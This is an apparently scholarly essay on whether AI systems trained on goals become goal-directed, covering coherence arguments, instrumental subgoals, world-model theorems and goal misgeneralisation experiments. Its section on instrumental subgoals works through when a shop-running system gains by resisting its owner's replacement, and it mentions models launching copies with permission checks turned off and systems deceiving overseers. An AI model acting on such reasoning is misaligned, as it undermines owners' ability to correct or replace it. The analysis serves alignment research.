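Yudkowsky explains the reasoning with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They have a mushroom slice and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. They end up with the topping they started with and one penny less. If they paid a dollar for every swap, they would lose $3 a round. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would prevent this. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments*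 begins with an example in which a dean takes a $20 bribe to replace one job contract with another that the candidate prefers.

The same reasoning applies to trade-offs. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child but refuses a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, the hospital could have saved more lives for less money. An administrator who avoids such waste will act as though a life has a consistent price, even without thinking of a figure. When outcomes are uncertain, the argument goes, an agent must weight utilities by something like probabilities. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* states the general idea that if no consistent ranking fits an agent's behaviour, some other strategy would have served it better.

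Yudkowsky notes that none of this determines what an agent should value. But this may seem to show that giving a system a goal, and making it good enough at pursuing that goal, makes it an agent.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let $h^*$ be the complete history of what a system actually does, and define

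$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system maximises this function. Even the person who lost $300 on pizza gets the highest possible score from a function that assigns 1 to exactly those 300 swaps. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and so doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

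The construction works because it lets utility depend on the whole history. If utility depends only on the final slice and the remaining money, no utility function explains paying to keep returning to the same slice. But that restriction assumes the system cares about results, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important link between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, though not a proof that it will arise. Training could be one source of this pressure. If developers reward dry streets and penalise gate movements, training will discourage a controller from moving the gates needlessly. This is a good reason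 to expect goal-directed behaviour from systems trained on results, but a much weaker reason to expect it from a model trained only to predict text.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the theorems themselves. According to the best-known one, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as though it maximises expected utility. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity rules out circular preferences like those in the pizza example. Independence means that a preference for X over Y still holds when each is mixed with the same chance of Z. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed. Thornley points out that the theorem doesn't cover exploitation. Money-pump arguments are separate attempts to show that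 agents who violate an axiom will lose out, and each has to succeed on its own.

Completeness shows why the separate argument matters. Suppose an agent can't rank a holiday against a piano, even if the holiday comes with $100. It might swap the holiday plus $100 for the piano, then swap the piano for the holiday alone, losing $100. It can avoid this loss and still have incomplete preferences if it refuses any option worse than one it has already given up.

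Coherence arguments can help describe how a system that cares about results should choose, but they don't show that a system with an imposed goal will come to care about results.

### Long tasks and "wanting"

When AI systems were still poor at long projects, such as large and novel engineering work, Soares claimed that this was more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want much. Soares uses "wanting" only to describe behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

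The argument builds on Soares's point that hard plans are too big to write out in advance. Similarly, *Feedback is central to agency* notes that a self-driving car can follow a fixed list of turns on an empty road, but has to respond to its sensors in traffic. Suppose a project has 50 steps, each with a 95% chance of going as expected. A fixed plan succeeds with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If the system can recover from nine out of ten failures, each step works 99.5% of the time and the project succeeds about 78% of the time. But each recovery has to lead back to the same target.

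Soares calls the connection almost a tautology, which seems nearly right for whole systems but tells us less about their components. For example, the delivery program that changed routes after the roadworks kept returning to the goal of delivering on time, but its predictor had no such goal.

Soares also claims, with even less argument, that a system may pursue something other than what its developers trained or asked it to pursue. Human evolution favoured traits that left more descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. People's use of contraception shows that they don't want descendants above all, but an alien observing humans in ancestral conditions might have concluded that they did, because satisfying their other wants generally led to more descendants.

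The example also complicates Popa's distinction between own and assigned goals, because people's wants are their own even though evolution produced them. Popa could answer that evolution, unlike a designer, had no intentions. But if training produces a goal that no designer intended, calling it the designers' goal is odd. Evolution is limited evidence about AI, because it is a single case and differs from AI development, where developers can test a system and retrain it when they find an unwanted goal.

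### Proving a theorem and running a business

Claude's 30-hour formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is a long but bounded task. When a step fails, the system has to find the error or try another route while still aiming to prove the same theorem. So Soares's first claim applies, and the system behaves as though it wants a complete proof. But most of the obstacles are mathematical, and the task ends when the proof checker accepts the last step, which leaves the system with nothing to maintain or defend.

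The system also has little room here to pursue the wrong goal. A system that wanted the checker's approval would behave like one that wanted a correct proof, unless it found a fault in the checker. But a bounded task doesn't guarantee that the system will behave well while working on it. More computing power might help with a proof, and a system with access to the computer's settings might try to get it. In Anthropic's rare cases of models launching copies with permission checks turned off, the models also did so to carry out users' tasks.

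Running a business involves many more kinds of obstacle. Suppliers go bankrupt, competitors cut prices and regulators change the rules. A system that kept a shop profitable for years despite all this would clearly want profit in Soares's sense. Many of its obstacles would be other people's decisions, possibly including the owner's decision to replace it. The system could also have learned to pursue many other things instead of profit, such as sales, customer ratings or the profit figure in the accounts. These might rise and fall with profit throughout training but stop doing so in the shop's first recession.

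Even so, the business could run without any one component that wants profit for years. Separate services could set each week's prices, order stock and write the staff rota, as in Drexler's picture of bounded services, while the owner decided what to do next. A persistent system also needn't try to overcome every obstacle. A good human manager works around a late delivery but accepts the owner's decision to close the shop. Soares's argument shows that a successful system must overcome the obstacles common in its task, but showing that it will treat its owner as one of them takes a further argument.

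### When instrumental subgoals follow

That further argument concerns instrumental subgoals, which are things a system pursues because they help with many different goals. Continued operation is the standard example. Suppose the owner plans to replace the system that runs the shop, and the system could prevent this at a cost of $c$. If its goal covers the next $T$ days, and the shop would earn $u_1$ a day with the system in charge and $u_0$ with the replacement, then the gain from resisting is

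$$T(u_1 - u_0) - c$$

Suppose that the shop earns $1,000 a day with the system in charge, and that resisting costs $5,000.

| The system's goal | Days that count | Daily profit with the replacement | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's profit this year | 365 | $900 | $31,500 |
| The shop's profit this week | 7 | $900 | −$4,300 |
| The shop's profit this year | 365 | $1,050 | −$23,250 |
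| The shop's profit on days when the owner wants the system in charge | 0 | $900 | −$5,000 |

The first two rows differ only in duration. A subgoal that uses resources now is worth pursuing only if there is enough time for its benefits to outweigh them, and the same is true of saving money or acquiring more computers. In the third row, the replacement is better, so a system whose goal is the shop's profit has a reason to let itself be replaced.

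The last row changes the scope of the goal, meaning which results count. Once the owner wants the system gone, later profits no longer count, so resisting wastes $5,000. This is only a partial solution because a system with that goal could still benefit from influencing what the owner wants. Scope can also limit the means, as in a chess program that chooses only among legal moves.

Achieving the goal must also depend on events outside the system, and the system must represent those events. A model that sets prices from last week's sales may not represent its owner's plan to replace it, so it would never make the calculation above. Theorems about world models suggest that a system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must represent its surroundings, although those surroundings might be only a game or a proof checker.

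A system that represents all this still needs to be able to act on it. Dung argues that goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all bear on whether an AI system might seek power, while the relevance of intentionality is unclear. If a system waits for prompts or relies on people to carry out its plans, people who notice a problem can stop helping. Dung adds that this may not work, because the system might deceive them or become more independent. A system could therefore be dangerous without reflecting on its goal or endorsing it as its own.

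An imposed goal can easily lack the properties that make these subgoals worthwhile. People usually ask for something that can be finished, such as a proof or a week's prices, and they expect it within a budget and without interference in anything else. A model that has learned to act like a human manager may treat those limits as part of the job. Training by reward often has a limited time horizon too. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ per day, a reward a year away counts for less than 3% of its value, so training gives the system little reason to prepare for it.

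But the discount describes how developers score the system, and experiments on learned goals have shown that what a system learns may be different. Suppose developers train the shop's system in simulated runs of 90 days. A system that learned to "maximise profit until day 90" might earn almost the same reward as one that learned to "maximise profit", if nothing in the runs makes it worth sacrificing profit now for profit after they end. A system with the second goal would have a reason to resist replacement in a shop that stays open for years.

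## What theorems show about the inside of a system that achieves goals

The shop's owner might not be able to tell from 90-day simulated runs which goal the system had learned, so it would help to have a theorem for inferring what is inside a system from what it achieves. Researchers have proved several such theorems about world models and memory, but proving them about goals has turned out to be much harder.

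### The agent structure problem

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth posed the question in more detail in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Suppose a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of possible states, as flood defences do if they keep a street two miles away dry in all weathers. Wentworth wants a proof that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, for example, the system gets larger. This would be a selection theorem, a result about the internal structure a system is likely to have if training, evolution or another process selected it for its behaviour.

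Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part of a system that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan. Very little else passes between it and the rest of the system. The term doesn't mean listing every action and checking its consequences, as the sluice-gate program did. The world model is another such part, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process.

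Wentworth does not count a proof that a system merely behaves as though it had these parts, which excludes the coherence theorems. A proof also has to cover environments with hidden facts, because the real world is full of them. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that includes Alex Altair, describes the claim as a "pre-formal conjecture". Researchers have not yet agreed on definitions precise enough to make it provable. LessWrong's topic page, *Agent-Structure Problem*, still presented it as an open question in March 2026.

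### Why a lookup table is a counterexample

Suppose an engineer makes a table of what an excellent flood controller does after every possible sequence of gauge readings. A program that looks up the right row and moves the gates accordingly will behave exactly like the original controller, but it doesn't search for plans or predict what the river will do.

Such a table would be absurdly large. If the gauge has ten possible readings and reports every ten minutes, there are $10^{144}$ possible sequences in a single day. This is why researchers want to limit the size of the system. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a 2025 essay, works out the smallest table that could store a given set of inputs and outputs, even with the best possible compression:

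$$L = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{N}{n_i}$$

Here $L$ is the length in bits, $N$ is the total number of entries (inputs and outputs), and $n_i$ is how often the $i$-th distinct entry appears. Suppose a controller responds correctly to 32,768 situations, each needing a different response. A lookup table for this would have 65,536 entries that each appear once, and would need at least 65,536 × 16 bits, or about 1.05 million. If the controller's program is only a million bits long, it can't be a lookup table.

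The size of the smallest table also depends on how varied the right answers are. If the gates have only four settings, each right in a quarter of the situations, the table shrinks to about 620,000 bits and could fit in the program. The essay therefore recommends testing a system on inputs that call for many different outputs.

A size limit doesn't exclude short programs that do well because their surroundings are simple. For example, a robot can always get out of a maze whose walls are all connected by keeping one hand on the wall, without a map or a plan. Researchers therefore also want the system to succeed in a wide variety of environments, where simple tricks should eventually fail. Variety also requires larger tables, because they need a row for every new situation.

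These limits exclude the pure cases, but many others remain. For example, a program could calculate the last digit of a number and then look up that digit's square in a table with ten rows. One commenter on the essay pointed out that almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup. Even if a program is too short to be a table, it may be calculating a different function that happens to agree with the intended one on every test. Nobody has proved the main step, that a small program which succeeds in varied environments must have a world model and a search.

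### Steering the world without planning

Commenters on Wentworth's essay looked for things that control distant events without planning. One example was a black hole, which draws matter from far away into a tiny region. Alex Flint suggested a virus that makes people all over the world cough, and a computer whose owner has set it to exploit a security flaw and take over thousands of others the next day.

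Adam Jermyn replied that the last two don't steer robustly. People develop immunity or invent vaccines, and somebody fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another flaw. That seems a good answer to both cases, and it shows how much Wentworth's statement of the problem depends on the word "robustly".

Evolution is a harder case, since it does adapt. Flint imagined a computer that sends out simple robots every day and makes more of the kinds that collected the most of some resource the day before. None of the robots plans, and it is hard to point to a world model anywhere in the process. Flint then imagined a faster version, in which the computer uses the robots' videos to train a predictor of how well a robot program will do, and searches for the program with the best predicted result. This version has a clear world model and a clear search, though the change was meant only to save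 time.

Flint also described a way to entangle a world model with a search. An ordinary planner might first work out the most likely state of the world and then improve its plan. The entangled version repeatedly samples possible world models and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, making larger adjustments for models that fit the evidence better. Flint argued that it should eventually reach the same plan without ever storing an overall view of the world. However, it generally needs more computation. If Flint is right, no theorem can show that every successful system has separate parts, but one might still show that the most efficient systems do.

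### Earlier theorems about control

The good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is much weaker than the idea it is famous for, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem covers a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, and Conant and Ashby counted this rule for choosing actions as a model. But the rule could be to do the same thing in every state, so if keeping a river gate shut were always best, a gate that had rusted shut would count as a model of the river.

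The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham formalised in 1976 for a class of control systems, is more informative. Suppose the gates have to hold the river at a constant level despite the tide. Once the level is constant, the controller's error signal stays at zero and no longer carries information about the tide. The gates still have to move in time with the tide, so the controller must contain something that oscillates at the tide's frequency.

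This is a definite conclusion about the controller, but it applies only once the controller has reached its target and stays there. A real agent also has to get from bad states to good ones. The match can also be coincidental. A clock can keep time with the tide without responding to it, and it would not adjust if a storm delayed high water.

Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Suppose a town's pump and its drain tend to fail together. An agent can use that correlation alone to predict the next failure in an unchanged town. If somebody replaces the pump, the agent also needs to know whether the pump was causing the drain to fail or the other way round.

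### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is good at achieving such goals, its choice is evidence about which option is more likely to succeed.

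The proof uses many choices of this kind to work out the probabilities. Let $p$ be the chance that opening a gate at high water lowers the river within an hour. The agent must open the gate at high water on ten occasions, and its first action commits it to one of two outcomes:

- The river falls at most $r$ times.
- The river falls more than $r$ times.

Suppose $p$ is 0.7. The river then has a 65% chance of falling more than six times, but only a 38% chance of falling more than seven times. A perfect agent will therefore bet on "more than $r$" when $r$ is 6 or lower, and switch to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 7. An observer can infer from the switch that $p$ is roughly 0.7. With 100 occasions, the switch comes at 70, which gives a more precise estimate. Repeating this for every action and every pair of states gives a world model, which is the complete set of probabilities of moving from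 one state to another after each action.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let $n$ be the depth of the goals, meaning the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. Let $\delta$ be the agent's maximum failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered probability $\hat p$ satisfies

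$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.7$, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Error if $\delta = 0.1$ | Error if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The depth of the goals affects this guarantee more than the failure rate does. An agent that achieves very long goals only half as often as the best possible agent must still encode fairly accurate probabilities. Relative to the event's probability, the guarantee is weaker for rare events. If $p$ is 0.001, the depth is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. This matters for flood defences, which exist to deal with rare events.

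The researchers also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

### Replacing the worst case with an average

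Real systems often do well at most tasks and terribly at a few, so the assumption that a system does well at every goal is hard to meet. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average, and allows it to choose at random.

Nayebi reduces the problem to a bet between two options, exactly one of which will turn out to be right. Three quantities matter:

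- The margin $m$ is how far the better option's chance of success is above one half.
- The wrong-choice probability $w$ is how often the agent picks the worse option.
- The regret $\delta$ is the proportion of the best possible chance of success that the agent gives up.

The better option succeeds with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}-m$. Each wrong choice therefore costs $2m$, and dividing the average cost by the best possible chance of success gives the regret:

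$$\delta = \frac{2mw}{\frac{1}{2}+m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Suppose the river will fall with probability 0.8 if the gate opens, so $m$ is 0.3. The fraction is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. If the agent's regret is 0.075, then $w$ is 0.075/0.75, or 0.10. This is correct because an agent that picks the better option 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is 7.5% below 0.8.

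The same regret is compatible with many more mistakes when the bet is closer:

| Margin $m$ | Better option's chance of success | Wrong-choice probability if $\delta = 0.075$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

When the margin is 0.01, even an agent that always chose wrongly would have regret below 0.04. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but not that it can judge outcomes with close to even odds.

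Nayebi then combines bets like those in the gate example to estimate the transition probabilities. If we treat margins below 0.3 as too close to be informative, the average error is at most about

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\bar\delta}{0.75}$$

plus a small term that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Here $\bar\delta$ is the average regret over the bets. With a depth of 10,000 and an average regret of 0.0075, this comes to 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. Greater depth reduces the first term but not the second. That is a cost of the weaker assumption, since in the bound by Richens and colleagues enough depth makes the error as small as we like.

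### Why one-step goals are not enough

Suppose the agent opens the gate once instead of ten times, and bets on whether the river will fall. It should bet that the river will fall whether the chance is 0.7 or 0.95, so its choice doesn't reveal which is right. With ten openings, it should switch from betting on "more than $r$" to betting on "at most $r$" at $r = 7$ if the chance is 0.7 and at $r = 10$ if it is 0.95, so it has to distinguish the two chances to bet well. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even rough transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state.

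This also makes sense outside the proofs. Suppose opening the gate has either a 90% or a 95% chance of working, and building a sandbag wall instead has a 25% chance of protecting the town. If the gate has to work only once, it is better than the wall in both cases. If it has to work 20 times in a row, its chance of success is about 12% in the first case and 36% in the second, so the right choice depends on a difference of 5 percentage points in the gate's reliability.

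Depth isn't the only requirement, because the recovery proofs also need the agent to succeed at many different goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much we can learn from an agent that is optimal for just one. They start from complete ignorance about an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and consider agents that choose an action from the current state alone. Each of the $A^S$ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Finding out which policy is optimal therefore provides exactly

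$$\log_2 A^S = S \log_2 A$$

bits of information about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits, while describing the environment fully takes 360 separate probabilities. Twenty bits is also exactly enough to record one of four actions for each of ten states, so a small lookup table would contain all the information in question. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a world model must take.

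*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) covers the cases in between, showing that competence at a limited set of tasks requires a partial world model. A system trained for one business or one town seems closer to this case. Nayebi also stresses that the structure an agent needs depends on which tasks it has to do well.

### When the agent cannot see everything

The council's gauge might read two metres when the river is rising fast, or when it is falling after a storm. Suppose the street will flood with probability 0.8 if the river is rising and 0.2 if it is falling. A controller that uses only the latest reading has to make the same bet in both cases, or randomise in the same way. If the cases are equally common, it will bet wrongly half the time on average. Each wrong bet has a regret of 0.75, so its average regret is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. A controller with lower regret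 must have kept some information about earlier readings. Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this argument to any two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets.

Recovering the agent's predictions is harder when the environment is partly hidden. Nayebi gives an example of two such environments that have different probabilities but the same best choice for every simple bet. This can be solved by letting the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds. If it prefers the event to a lottery with a 60% chance of winning, but not to one with an 80% chance, it is treating the event's probability as between 60% and 80%. Repeating the choice with odds inside that range narrows it further.

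*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state. The agent must still achieve goals about the true state, such as a dry street, and not just about what it observes, such as a low gauge reading. If the goals concern only observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, if its gauge always shows the same number, it can predict the gauge without learning anything about the river.

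### Goals and search are still missing

Most of these theorems take the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues define a policy as a function that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. If someone replaces "keep the street dry" with "keep the reservoir full", a competent agent pursues the new goal. The proofs neither assume nor derive a goal that lasts after the input changes. Harwood and colleagues fix a single reward, but it is part of their description of the task, and the agent need not represent it.

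A world model doesn't distinguish an agent from a predictor either. A predictor that could correctly answer every question about what would happen if the council opened a particular gate would have an excellent world model and no goal. Not all predictors are that good. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that a model of what tends to follow an action in recorded data "is not automatically an interventional world model", meaning a model of what the action would cause. The delivery predictor had this problem because its data on route A came only from quiet mornings, but a predictor can overcome the problem without acquiring a goal.

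Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but the theorems don't show that the agent uses that model to search for plans. Their proof depends on what the agent does, not how it is built, so an impossibly large table listing an action for every history and goal would satisfy it too. Cifuentes also noticed that in the partly hidden case, an optimal agent can make one calculated choice at the start and then move entirely at random, because random movement eventually completes the required attempts and there is no penalty for being slow.

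Nayebi comes a little closer to showing that something persists inside a successful agent. If the best bet depends on a hidden condition that lasts for a while, such as a blocked culvert, the agent must keep track of that condition across tasks. Nayebi compares the variables that track it to some functions of emotion, because they can influence behaviour very generally. But the memory that the culvert is blocked is still knowledge about the world, and an agent that wanted to flood the street would need it too.

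A theorem showing that a system searches would need to assume a limit on the system's size or computation, since otherwise the system could be a lookup table. It would also have to show that some part of the system uses the world model to turn goals into plans, so that changing the world model would change the plans. Finding a world model isn't enough, because the system may not be using it, as with the rough map that Arghal and colleagues found inside a language model.

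A theorem about goals would have to start with a system that pursues an outcome when nobody is currently supplying the goal, and show that something inside the system determines which outcome it pursues, even in new circumstances. Experiments on animals suggest what the behavioural evidence might look like. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers move the water in a maze after a rat has learned its location. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it represents the water as a goal and isn't just following a habit.

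Even then, several goals might explain the same behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that fully determining an agent's reward function requires knowing its optimal behaviour in several environments. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that differences between an agent's world model and the real world also limit what we can infer about its goals. For example, a controller that lets the high street flood might have a goal other than keeping the streets dry, or its model of the river might be wrong.

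No theorem yet seems to prove that a competent system must have a lasting goal or carry out a search. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), one of the nearest results from that year, studies how much information about a goal a system must keep to choose its actions. But the goal is again an input to the policy. For now, whether a trained system keeps pursuing a goal after the reward is gone has to be tested by experiment.

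## How systems trained by reward behave in new situations

Training by reward makes actions more likely when their results are better than expected. In the simplest method, the adjustment to the system's weights after action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they produce, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. $A$ is how much better the result was than expected, and the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely. The formula uses only situations that came up in training. Each adjustment also changes what the system would do in other situations, because the same weights determine its behavior in all of them, but no reward corrects those changes.

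Suppose a character in a video game can go left or right. Its policy gives a direction $w_c$ points if the coin is that way and $w_r$ points if that way is right. The coin is always on the right in training, so the character goes right with probability $\sigma(w_c + w_r)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The reward raises the total without determining the split. If the total reaches 4 and somebody then moves the coin to the left, the split decides what happens:

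| Points for the coin | Points for going right | Goes right in training | Goes right when the coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 88% |

All three policies earn the same reward in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the policy a real network learns depends on what it learns easily and on chance, such as its random starting weights.

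In a new level, the character might get stuck against a wall because it can no longer play competently. It might fetch the coin, which would mean the intended goal has carried over. Or it might jump over every obstacle but go past the coin to the right-hand end, which is goal misgeneralisation. The flood controller that keeps the gauges dry after somebody moves them to a bridge is another example. Shah and colleagues also require that the system could have achieved the intended goal, at least after a little extra tuning. They don't require it to represent a goal internally.

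A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned in training to follow an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it from one penalty to the next, even though it could see its reward falling. Acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), incompetence and wrong goals also need different remedies, because a better model of the world should make a planning system less clumsy but could also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

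### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

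Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, which makes sense because those were the only levels in which going right and going to the coin earned different rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses cases in which such levels are rarer. If one level in a thousand has a misplaced coin, ignoring the coin barely lowers the average reward, so training for average reward may leave the problem in place. Training to reduce the worst shortfall on any level makes that level matter. The paper proves that such training, if it succeeds, rules out goal misgeneralisation in its formal setting. In grid-world tests, existing methods of this kind helped but didn't always find the policy that the proof describes.

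It is harder to say what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue, because "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" predict the same run through an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and carried on through it every time. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. The critic and the component that chose the agent's actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, although they were trained together on the same reward.

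In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake. This is a little like the behaviour of the language model in the maze experiments of Arghal and colleagues, which drifted towards keys it didn't need.

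Saying that a system learned a single wrong goal can also oversimplify its behavior. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner. In some new mazes the agent went to that corner, and in others it went to the cheese.

### 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training much more systematically. Their agents see an 8 × 8 maze as an image and move one square at a time. They gain 1 point for reaching the goal object and lose 0.1 for every other move, and the attempt ends after 200 moves. Goal objects come in three colours and four shapes, giving 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, starting from random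 weights. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different second goal. Including the original 12, the main analysis covered 108 agents.

These agents had only seen one object at a time. The tests put two objects in each maze, some with a colour or shape that was new to the agents. Each agent attempted 100 mazes for each of the 276 pairs, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if either.

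To find out whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score $V$ for each agent and assumed that

$$P(\text{A rather than B}) = \sigma(V_A - V_B)$$

If a cross scores 1 point more than a ring, and a ring 1 point more than a plus sign, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time and the cross over the plus sign 88% of the time. No set of scores fits circular preferences like those in the pizza example. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure covers nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

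The training did not require this, because the reward never depended on a choice between a blue ring and a green cross. The agent could have had a separate, unrelated habit for each pair, and the scores would then have predicted its choices no better than chance.

The agents chose objects that shared features with their training goals, but some features influenced their choices more than others. An agent trained to reach a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things, while an agent trained to reach a red diamond went for red things and showed little preference for diamonds. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

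### Why earlier goals persist

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds at the end, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the first goal was instead a red diamond, which shares its colour with the red cross, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red but produced a much weaker preference for crosses than training on a red cross from the start did.

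Brown and Young explain both effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. The real network has 4.8 million weights. The model replaces them with ten numbers, $w$, and calculates an object's value from a list of its features, $\phi$:

$$V = \phi \cdot S w$$

The table $S$ is the same for every agent. It records how quickly agents learn to value each feature, and how far training on one feature spills over to others. The model then simulates training as a series of small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. The value of the goal rises towards a ceiling of $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ allows for agents being less than perfect. If a stage of training on goal $g$ lasts long enough to reach the ceiling, its overall effect is

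$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - V_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi_g$$

The numerator is the value that the goal still lacks. With the published estimates of $S$ and $\tau$, and with $w$ starting at zero, the formula gives these values:

| Training | Value of a red cross | Value of a blue diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | −0.17 | 1.43 |
| Red cross | 1.43 | −0.12 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1.43 | 1.30 |

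Learning to value the red cross barely lowers the value of the blue diamond. The two objects share no features, and the second stage contains no blue diamonds, so the agent loses nothing by still valuing one. If the first goal is a red diamond instead, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 when the second stage begins. Training then has only 0.83 left to add, so it changes $w$ 58% as much as it would if the value started at zero, and the agent learns less about crosses.

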